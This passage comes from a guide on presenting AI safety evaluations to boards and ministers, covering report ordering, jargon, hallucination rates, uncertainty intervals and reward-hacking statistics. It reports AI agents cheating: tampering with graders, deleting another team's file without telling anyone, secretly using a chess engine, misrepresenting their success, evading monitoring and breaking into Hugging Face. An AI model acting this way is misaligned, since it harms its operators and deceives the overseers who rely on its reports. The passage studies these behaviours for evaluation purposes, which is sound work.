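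That other committee published its findings on November 18. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), members of Parliament praised AISI's work but warned that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

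The committee listed ten gaps. Four concern information: the UK has no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release and no compulsory incident reporting. The government also lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee found too few controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. It considered liability and redress inadequate and whistleblowers poorly protected. Finally, the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

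That last gap, which the committee put first, causes the most trouble for report authors. If the government has not decided how much risk is acceptable, an official can't easily name the finding that would change her mind. The lack of a power to halt deployment also limits what a report can usefully recommend, since advice to delay a release doesn't help a minister who cannot order a delay. She could ask AISI for another test, press the company in public, warn hospitals and banks, or bring in a bill, and the report should include the evidence for whichever of these she is considering. Even new powers would have limited effect, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

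Amodei has proposed that legislation should cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the overall pace of development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access like that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei runs Anthropic, which such a law would regulate, and he may favour rules the company already follows. Still, if embedded evaluators could report to officials, ministers could question them as well as the company.

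### The Columbia slide

Once the author knows the decision, she can sort the findings by how much they bear on it. A well-known example of engineers getting this wrong comes from NASA. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors spent the next week assessing the damage, and on January 24 they briefed managers with slides from Boeing. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

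One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration." The engineers had used a computer model called Crater to predict how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests, so the title suggested that the real damage was probably less than predicted. Further down, the engineers acknowledged that foam could do serious damage once it got through a tile's hard coating. Near the bottom they wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database." In the final bullet, in the smallest type, they listed the volume of the ramp, the part of the insulation that had come off, as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test piece.

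The reassuring title was based on tests with pieces of foam up to 640 times smaller than the one that hit the wing. A manager had to read to the last line and divide the first figure by the second to find that out.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, analysed the slide in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*. He found that the engineers had used "significant" or "significantly" five times, to mean anything from a detectable effect in a calibration test to damage that could kill the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included his analysis in its 2003 report and said it was easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. The board's own best estimate was that the foam was about 400 times larger than the test pieces, which still gave little reason to be reassured by the slide's title.

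The slide was only a small part of what went wrong, and a better one might have changed nothing. Managers had already turned down requests for pictures of the wing, and after many earlier foam strikes they had come to see foam mainly as a maintenance problem. The team running the mission heard an oral summary of the analysis. The board counted eight missed opportunities to learn more about the damage. The slide was about tiles, whereas the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material.

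The engineers could have found the important line at the time, though it is easier to spot now that we know how the flight ended. For each bullet, they could have asked whether the title would still hold if that bullet were true. The title depended on the tests, and the last two bullets showed that the tests didn't cover this case. A slide that began with the decision might have read, "We can't tell from our tests whether the wing is safe, because the foam was up to 640 times larger than anything we tested. We need pictures of the wing."

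An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose evaluators run an AI agent 500 times on tasks lasting up to two hours and see no unauthorised actions, but customers will let it work for five days at a time. "No unauthorised actions in 500 runs" would be an accurate title. But if the board is deciding whether to allow five-day runs, the title should also say that these are 60 times as long as the longest test.

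### An order for AI reports

The Columbia case and the EU's Model Report suggest a general order for the first page of an AI report. The list below applies that order to Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In this example, the reader is a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust deciding whether to request an external review.

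1. **Conclusion.** Anthropic judges that the model cannot stand in for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons.
2. **What would change it.** Anthropic has not named a test score or expert rating that would.
3. **Strongest contrary evidence.** In an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, the best team without a plant specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.
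4. **What nobody tested.** Every team had the model, so Anthropic does not know how well they would have done without it.
5. **Decision requested.** Will the Trust ask for an external review of this judgement before the next risk report?

The second line is awkward for Anthropic but may be the most useful one to the trustee. A reader of a long system card arranged by type of test is unlikely to notice that this line is missing. Here the author has to fill it in, even if with an admission.

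The fourth item should include only omissions that could overturn the conclusion, such as the missing comparison in this case. Evaluators could list hundreds of things they haven't tested, and a long list would bury the one that matters as effectively as the Boeing slide did.

Many business writers would put the request first because busy people stop reading. If it comes last, the trustee sees the contrary evidence before anyone asks her to agree. An author can get most of both benefits by putting the question in the heading and keeping everything to one page.

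Long technical documents usually follow a different order. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the executive summary starts on page 9 and the limitations of the misalignment analysis start on page 67, just before the overall assessment of that risk. Specialists would probably prefer this order because it lets them follow the argument. But a director may never reach page 67, so the summary also has to include any limitation that could change her decision.

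The evidence for this order is thin. It comes from one disaster, one regulatory code and some reasoning about what readers need. A trial with directors might show that a different order works better.

### Who does the sorting

A sceptical director might object that whoever sorts the findings also steers the decision. Order alone can influence people. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), Miller and Krosnick found that candidates in Ohio elections often did better when listed first on the ballot, by about 2.5 percentage points on average in the affected races. The effect on directors may be smaller, because they know more about their choices than many voters do about candidates for minor offices. But unlike a ballot printer, a report's writer also chooses what to leave out.

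The objection is especially strong when the people who approve the report also make the decision, as Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer do. They have a strong incentive to believe they decided well, and they may sincerely regard the evidence against their decision as unimportant.

Leaving the findings unsorted doesn't solve the problem. A director who receives 200 pages in no useful order will read whatever she happens to open, or ask a colleague what matters and let the colleague steer her. Making the sorting visible and letting more than one person do it works better. Before the results arrive, a director can write down which finding would change her mind, so that she notices if the author puts it in an appendix. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can choose the strongest contrary evidence. Anthropic already sends the internal feedback to the board and the Trust along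 with the risk report, which gives them a second opinion about what matters, if they have time to read it.

Whoever writes the list of options may have even more influence than whoever sorts the findings. For example, "release now or delay four weeks" leaves out releasing the model to fewer customers and not releasing it at all. The reader should therefore see the list early, while there is still time to add an option and gather the evidence needed to assess it.

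Starting from the decision also has a drawback, because evaluators sometimes find things that don't bear on any planned decision. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident raised questions about how test systems are contained, which an author reporting strictly on whether to release a model could have left out as irrelevant. Evaluators therefore need a way to report surprising results that no one has asked about, and the reader may then have to start again with a different decision.

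## Cutting jargon without losing the meaning

Once an author has chosen and ordered the findings, she has to word them for people who don't do this work. Cutting jargon is the first of the five practices for cross-functional teams. Experiments mostly favour plain words, but some suggest that easy text can make readers overconfident.

### What jargon does to readers

For *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues recruited 650 American adults from an online panel. Everyone read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half the readers got versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest got the same information in simpler words. Some of those who got the jargon could hover over a term to see a definition.

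Participants then rated how easy the text was to process on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The wording accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. The definitions made no detectable difference.

This result is weaker evidence against glossaries than it seems, because the researchers measured how easy the text felt, not how much readers understood. One of the items they averaged was whether the terms felt familiar, which a definition can't do much to change. Readers also had to look up each definition, and some presumably didn't. A definition in the same sentence as the term might work better, and it could improve understanding even if the text still felt difficult.

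*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) reported further results from the same 650 people, so the two papers amount to one experiment. According to Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*, people who read the jargon felt less informed about science and less qualified to discuss it, even when they had definitions. A board director who feels that way could stay quiet when she most needs to ask a question.

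Bullock and colleagues also found that people who struggled with the text resisted its message more, and that people who resisted more saw greater risk in the technology and supported it less. They estimated that plain wording, through this chain, lowered perceived risk by 0.11 points on the seven-point scale and raised support by 0.08. Both effects are small, and because the researchers measured everything in one sitting, they can't be sure that one step caused the next.

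The direction of the effect still matters to an oversight body, because the plain version seems to have made the technology look slightly safer even though the facts were the same. A scientist who wants public support will welcome that, but a director voting on a release needs to judge the risk on the evidence alone. A company that wants her vote may gain a little from easy-to-read prose, even if every word is true.

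Jargon can also make a weak argument look better than it is. *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo, in which nearly 6,700 people rated complete or circular explanations written in plain or technical language, and concludes that jargon can be satisfying but misleading. For example, "The model poses limited hazard because its risk profile remains attenuated" sounds like a reason, but it only means that the model isn't very dangerous because it isn't very dangerous. If it were written that plainly, most directors would ask for a better reason.

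### When a text is too easy

In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) had laypeople read articles on health issues, some written for the public and others for experts, and then asked them how they would advise a friend. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reported that readers of the popular articles trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult someone more knowledgeable, although those articles were far from thorough. Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. In their view, as the British Psychological Society explained, technical language reminds readers that an issue is complicated, and easy texts lack this reminder.

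Suppose a director reads that a model "refused almost all dangerous biology questions." She understands every word, so she may not think to ask who wrote the questions or whether they resembled what a determined attacker would type.

Media psychologists at the University of Cologne found that viewers understood scientific studies better from simpler video summaries. But the viewers also found the simpler videos more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate the studies themselves.

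*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon. The experiment did not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon, and the plainer text made the author seem more honest and better intentioned. Scharrer may have found those harmful effects because her popular articles differed from the expert ones in more than vocabulary. Journalists also leave out details and caveats, and those may remind readers of what they don't know more than jargon does. If so, an author can safely cut jargon as long as she keeps the important caveats.

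Prior beliefs may also affect whether easy texts make readers overconfident. In *Information easiness affects non-experts’ evaluation of scientific claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) described this overconfidence as a tendency of people with no prior beliefs about the issue, and set out to test people who do have them. A director who has sat through several releases probably has beliefs about AI risk. She also has legal duties and advisers, unlike someone filling in an online survey.

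The experiments suggest that a director's own feelings are a poor guide to when she should ask for help. She may feel unqualified to ask after reading a difficult text, or see no need to after reading an easy one. The report's writer can tell her directly, with a line such as "We can't judge whether a trained biologist would get more help from the model than our students did. Ask the outside reviewer, who thinks one would." None of these experiments tested such a line, but it takes up little room.

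### Which words to change

An author can replace a technical term when readers don't need the exact word. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's models occupy most of the "Cost per Task Pareto frontier". A finance director could read "at most prices, the best-scoring model is one of OpenAI's" instead and lose nothing. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" a difficult mathematics benchmark with a score of 98%. "The model scored 98%, so this test can't show much further progress" is longer, but it gives a board the consequence as well as the score.

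A report writer sometimes needs help putting a term into plain language. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which an outsider could take to mean deception that blocks something or deception about being blocked. The writer should ask the evaluator what the phrase means, because guessing would be worse than leaving it alone.

An editor should keep a term if a law or a company's policy attaches consequences to it. The same system card separates the evaluations for "High" biological capabilities from those for "Critical" ones because these are levels in OpenAI's safety framework. Changing "High" to "strong" to make the English smoother removes the link to the framework. Anthropic's phrase "highly capable" is even easier to lose because it sounds like ordinary praise. Only a "highly capable" model can make an external review compulsory, so an editor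 shouldn't replace the phrase with "very powerful", which describes almost any new model.

The definition of a term like "highly capable" should include what follows from it, in this case a possible review. The writer should then use the same term every time, even if it becomes repetitive, because a lawyer will assume that a new word means a new thing. The writer should also use as few such terms as possible, since definitions did not make the jargon feel any easier to Bullock's readers.

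Ordinary words with a technical sense, such as "threshold", probably mislead the most, since nobody thinks to ask about them. The experiments can't confirm this, because Bullock and colleagues used terms that were visibly technical. But the gap between the two meanings can be wide:

- **Safe.** An evaluator may mean that a model passed certain tests with its safeguards switched on. A minister may tell the public that it won't hurt anyone. The author should name the tests and the conditions.
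- **Uplift.** To a minister, "significant biological uplift" could sound like a medical advance. Evaluators usually mean extra help for someone trying to make a weapon. "How much further people got with the model than without it" is clearer.
- **Misalignment.** Most people would need to know which behaviour the writer has in mind, as two recent verdicts on OpenAI's models show.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they would go beyond what they had permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called the later GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned". He complained that it was bad at working out what users wanted and good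 at pursuing whatever an AI grader would reward.

The two verdicts are about different versions, but both could be true of a single model, because a model can stay within its permissions and still misread the request. A director choosing a model for her company would learn more from a description of the two behaviours than from the word "aligned".

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "hallucination" more broadly than most people, who think of an AI inventing something, such as a court case that never took place. The paper presents a test developed at Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 factual questions, hard enough that only an expert should know the answer. Models answer without looking anything up, and are instructed that it is better to decline than to be wrong. Another AI model grades each answer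 as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Answering 28.0 would count as a hallucination, although most people would call it a mistake.

The hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined).

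The rate is a percentage of a total that excludes correct answers. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A director could easily misread this as meaning that the model makes things up 59% of the time.

Suppose Astra answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The 59% rate applies only to the other 40, so the model gets about 24 of those wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 16.

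The figure of 60 is an assumption and may be too low. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 68% for the older Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra also got 68 right, the same 59% rate would mean about 19 wrong answers. A board therefore needs the accuracy as well as the rate.

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports both figures for two Google models. The counts in the table are per 100 questions.

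| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (60 right assumed) | 59% | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The Google models give far fewer wrong answers than Astra would. But the ratio of 59 to 4 exaggerates the difference between Astra and Argon, because Argon has more questions left over to decline. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

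A poor model can also have a low rate. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, less than half of Astra's, but it got only 16% of the questions right. That works out at about 22 wrong answers in every 100 questions, so a definite answer from Haiku was more likely to be wrong than right. With 60 right and 24 wrong, a bit more than a quarter of Astra's definite answers would be wrong. The comparison is rough because Haiku faced an older set of questions.

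Which model is better depends on the decision. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave an overall score of 43 to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, and 42 to Argon. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Astra got 63 right and about 19 wrong, while Argon got 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong. A hospital whose staff will act on answers without checking them should probably prefer Argon, while a research team that checks everything might prefer Astra.

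Argon's rate also fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, which a director could mistake for a major engineering improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that between the two results it had removed some questions, added others and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. The new questions probably explain most of the fall.

Journalists have trouble with these figures too. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the least likely model to hallucinate, but Carbon had the second-lowest rate, after Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) said that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time. That figure probably belongs to Argon, and "of the time" would be wrong for either model.

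If the measured accuracy were 60%, an author could write: "On 100 hard factual questions, without looking anything up, the model got about 60 right and 24 wrong. It declined to answer the rest or answered them only partly." This wording avoids the term "hallucination", and board members can understand it without knowing the formula.

### Checking the new sentence

An author can check for lost meaning in four steps. Suppose an evaluator writes, "The model remains below High, with limited uplift on long-horizon wet-lab planning, and its safeguards were robust to red-teaming."

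1. **List the terms.** Someone outside the field will pick out "long-horizon", "wet-lab" and "red-teaming". She may miss "uplift" and "robust", so the evaluator should mark the words that he uses in a special sense.
2. **Mark the terms that carry a decision.** Here that is "High", because the company's policy requires stronger safeguards at that level.
3. **Rewrite the sentence.** "Of 20 biology students who had the model, 6 produced a workable plan for a month of laboratory work, compared with 4 of 20 who didn't have it. Ten testers spent two weeks trying to get past the safeguards and failed. The company judges that the model is below 'High', the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards."
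4. **Ask the evaluator what the new sentence would wrongly allow.** He might reply that a minister could now announce that nobody can get past the safeguards, although real attackers will have more than two weeks. Or a director might assume that experts would gain as little as the students did, which nobody tested.

The last step works better than asking the evaluator whether the sentence is accurate. They would probably say yes, because every statement in it is true.

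A conscientious evaluator could keep finding misreadings until the rewritten sentence had more qualifications than the original, so the author should accept only corrections that could change a reader's decision. An evaluator who works for the developer may also be quicker to notice misreadings that make the model look bad. To counter this, the author can ask the evaluator for one misreading that would be too alarming and one that would be too reassuring.

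The 24% error rate in the sentence about Astra probably overstates how often the model will get customers' everyday questions wrong, since most of those are easier and the model can often look things up. But staff may not be able to spot the wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues warn that models often give wrong answers confidently, and a board deciding whether staff may rely on the model needs that warning next to the numbers.

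## Presenting rates, samples and uncertainty

A director who reads that a model got about 24 of 100 hard questions wrong still doesn't know how many it would get wrong on another 100. Readers need the uncertainty interval, which shows how far the number could be from the truth, whenever the other end of the range would lead to a different decision. Managers advise cross-functional teams to hide complex statistical procedures and show the result, and an author could easily take this as permission to leave out the interval too. But the advice applies only to how the analyst got the number, such as which formula she used or how she treated runs that crashed. Those details can go in an appendix, where a statistician can check them.

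Suppose a company's directors have agreed to let an AI agent work unsupervised if it cheats in fewer than 60 of every 1,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. The evaluators find cheating in 41 of 1,000 runs. If the uncertainty interval around that rate is 29 to 53 per 1,000, the directors can go ahead, but if it is 15 to 110, they can't yet tell whether the agent meets their limit. The same 1,000 runs can give either interval, depending on one assumption in the analysis, so authors need to consider which procedures to move to the appendix.

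### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Authors often leave intervals out because they fear readers will think less of the number, or of whoever produced it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether readers do, through four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

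In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was small enough to be chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report was about the same with and without the range (4.58 and 4.55), but lower with the vague sentence (4.19).

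When the researchers repeated the test, the vague sentence again reduced trust in the number but not in the writers. People's existing opinions on a topic affected how much they trusted the figures, though not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test on 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also read "range between 10% and 34%". This wide range lowered trust in the number only slightly and did not affect trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty could reduce both. In a further study of 2,309 people in the UK, a range also did little harm to trust when the figures were forecasts.

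Kerr and colleagues cite a conflicting experiment, in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally. The participants in all this research were members of the public with no decision to make. Still, the research gives report writers little reason to hide an interval, and good reason to avoid sentences like "these results are subject to uncertainty", which seem to reduce trust the most while giving readers the least information.

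Readers should rely less on a number that could be far off, so trust is not quite the right goal anyway. But they may not make that adjustment without help. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, and participants found the number about equally uncertain in every version. They probably didn't know whether 71,000 either way was a large error for an unemployment figure. A director won't know whether 4 points is a large error for a cheating rate either, so the author should add what the range means for the decision, for example "the range includes your limit of 60".

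### Officials as readers

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test policymakers, development practitioners and researchers. Participants stated their beliefs about development programmes, saw results from academic evaluations, and could then revise those beliefs. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about the programmes than the other groups, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

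In Vivalt and Coville's study of aid programmes, participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt describes this neglect as a bias in *Variance neglect*, since a result with a narrow interval should change people's beliefs more than the same result with a wide one. An AI minister who hopes that agents will make hospitals cheaper may be more readily persuaded by a reported cheating rate of 0.8% than by one of 62.8%, whatever the intervals. This is a guess, because good news in the study meant a bigger benefit rather than a smaller risk.

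In two experiments with Brazilian municipal governments, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and valued studies with larger samples more. When the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes, the mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Sample size is easier to grasp than an interval, which may explain why the officials paid attention to it. It can also mislead, since 1,000 runs may contain much less information than the number suggests.

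Officials can miss the size of an effect as well as its uncertainty. Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal officials to value programmes that differed in features such as how many people they reached. The valuations rose much less than the impact, as if a programme that helped ten times as many people were worth only two or three times as much. The officials responded more to impact when they saw two programmes side by side, or when the researchers converted the total cost into an annual cost per person helped.

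Both aids would fit easily into an AI report. An author can put the new model's rate next to the old model's rate and the board's limit, all per 1,000 runs. She still has to explain in words what the interval means, since neither aid covers that.

### Counts instead of percentages

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within a single group. These counts help most when a reader would otherwise have to combine several percentages.

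Suppose an agent cheats in 4.1% of runs. A monitoring program raises an alarm in 90% of the runs where the agent cheats, and in 5% of the runs where it doesn't. If the alarm goes off, how likely is it that the agent cheated? Many people would guess about 90%. Counting makes it easier:

- In 1,000 runs, the agent cheats in 41, and the monitor flags 37 of them.
- The agent is honest in the other 959, and the monitor wrongly flags 48 of them.
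- Of the 85 alarms, 37 are real, or about 44%.

If an agent cheats in only 8 of 1,000 runs, the same monitor would raise about 57 alarms, 7 of them real. A board deciding how many people to hire to investigate alarms would need to know this, and it is hard to see from the percentages.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 doctors problems of this kind about medical tests. The doctors got 10% right when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles and found that natural frequencies raised correct answers from about 4% to 24%.

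Counts help a lot, but about three-quarters of people given them still got the answer wrong. An author who knows that 37 of 85 alarms are real should print that rather than leave the directors to work it out. Rewriting a single percentage as a count, such as 4.1% as 41 in 1,000, probably helps less, because the reader has no other figures to combine it with. Its main advantage is that the author has to state what the 1,000 things are.

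Counts can also mislead readers. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, found that people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is nearly twice the first. An author who wants to alarm a minister can write "41,000 in a million" instead of "4.1%". The best protection is to use one denominator throughout, no larger than the smallest rate requires.

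A report can describe the same difference as "five times as often" or "33 more per 1,000 runs". A Cochrane review of 35 studies, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), found that people saw a reduction in risk as larger, and found it more persuasive, when researchers gave it in relative rather than absolute terms. A report that gives a ratio should also give the two counts behind it.

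### What Gray Swan counted

On December 1, 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of AI models. One test measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score, or appearing to finish a task, by cheating. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These three rates are equivalent to cheating in 8, 41 and 628 of every 1,000 runs.

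Faisal wrote that Astra cheated in 0.8% "of scenarios", which can't be right, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario. The percentages are of runs. The mistake matters most for Gemini, because cheating at least once in 62.8% of scenarios would be much less serious than cheating in 62.8% of runs. Readers have similar difficulty finding out what the 59% hallucination rate is a percentage of.

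By Faisal's definition, an agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring program, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. Few directors would think of that as "cheating" or "hacking", so a report needs an example as well as the rate.

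The definition can change the result completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang thought a model might reasonably count its tools as part of its ability, so he added a file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own thinking. In five more games, Astra never used the program. One evaluator could report that Astra always cheats at chess and another that it never does, and readers would need to see the instructions to understand why the reports differ.

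Evaluators can also miss cheating. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an AI monitor reads the record of each run, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. An author can show this by writing "at least" before the number. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that its figures are detections by its current tool and not an absolute claim about any model. That wording is accurate, but a minister might not realize that the true rate is probably higher.

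None of these rates measures how often agents cheat in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in a similar share. The 2% is not a correction to the 4.1%, because the sessions took place before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and the behaviours measured were narrower than those in Gray Swan's work. It does suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial tests.

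### How much 1,000 runs are worth

Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. Repeats like these resemble each other. If an agent finds an easy way to cheat in a scenario, it will probably find it again on the next try, so the repeat adds less information than a run in a new scenario would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a formula:

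effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs and *m* is the number of runs in each scenario. The correlation *r* measures how alike the runs within a scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs from different scenarios, and 1 if every run in a scenario has the same result.

If we assume that Gray Swan ran each of its 25 scenarios 40 times and that *r* is 0.3, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about 79, independent runs.

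The usual margin of error for a rate *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), with the effective sample size in place of *n*. The table shows how the margin on Fable's 4.1% depends on *r*.

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample | Margin on 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 204 | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 79 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 25 | 7.8 points |

An analyst who treats the runs as independent will therefore report a margin of 1.2 points when 4.4 may be more realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that correcting for dependence can more than triple the standard error, from which the margin is calculated, on popular AI tests. Gray Swan's published interval also looks much closer to the wider margin. Faisal gives it as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same 4.1% rate as Fable. That is about 3.3 points on either side, roughly what 140 independent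 runs would give.

The simple margin is rough when rates are small. For example, subtracting 4.4 points from 4.1% gives an impossible negative rate of cheating. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that never goes below zero, runs from about 1.5% to 11% for an effective sample of 79. The directors could not tell from this range, 15 to 110 per 1,000, whether their agent met the limit of 60. Astra's interval would be about 0.1% to 6.1%, which overlaps much of Fable's.

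Overlapping intervals don't show that the two models are equally honest. Both faced the same scenarios, so an analyst could compare them scenario by scenario and might find a clear difference. But a board shouldn't choose Astra over Fable just because 8 is less than 41. There is no such doubt about Gemini, whose interval would run from about 52% to 73%.

Journalists often rank models on differences smaller than the margin of error. The headline of 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's cybersecurity tests, named GPT-5.4 as the model that cheated most. It tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, compared with 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if every run were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the two rates are 1.5 points apart.

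The formula also helps a board decide what further testing to ask for. If *r* stays at 0.3, running each of the 25 scenarios 400 times instead of 40 would bring the total to 10,000 runs but raise the effective sample only from 79 to 83. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 250 scenarios, four runs each, would raise the effective sample to 526. Writing new scenarios is harder than rerunning existing ones, which may be why evaluators don't already do this.

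An average can also hide where an agent cheats. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4.0%, almost the same as Fable. An agent that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario would get the same score. The directors could keep the first agent away from one kind of task, but the second would need supervision on all of them. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, so an author can check where an agent cheated before writing about the average.

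Corrections of this kind do not make the scenarios typical of a company's own work. The interval covers other scenarios like these, but a customer may use the agent for something quite different or use many agents together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents and found that agents copied one another's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in teams could therefore see little cheating for weeks and then a great deal at once, and tests of single agents would give little warning.

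### When no test has failed

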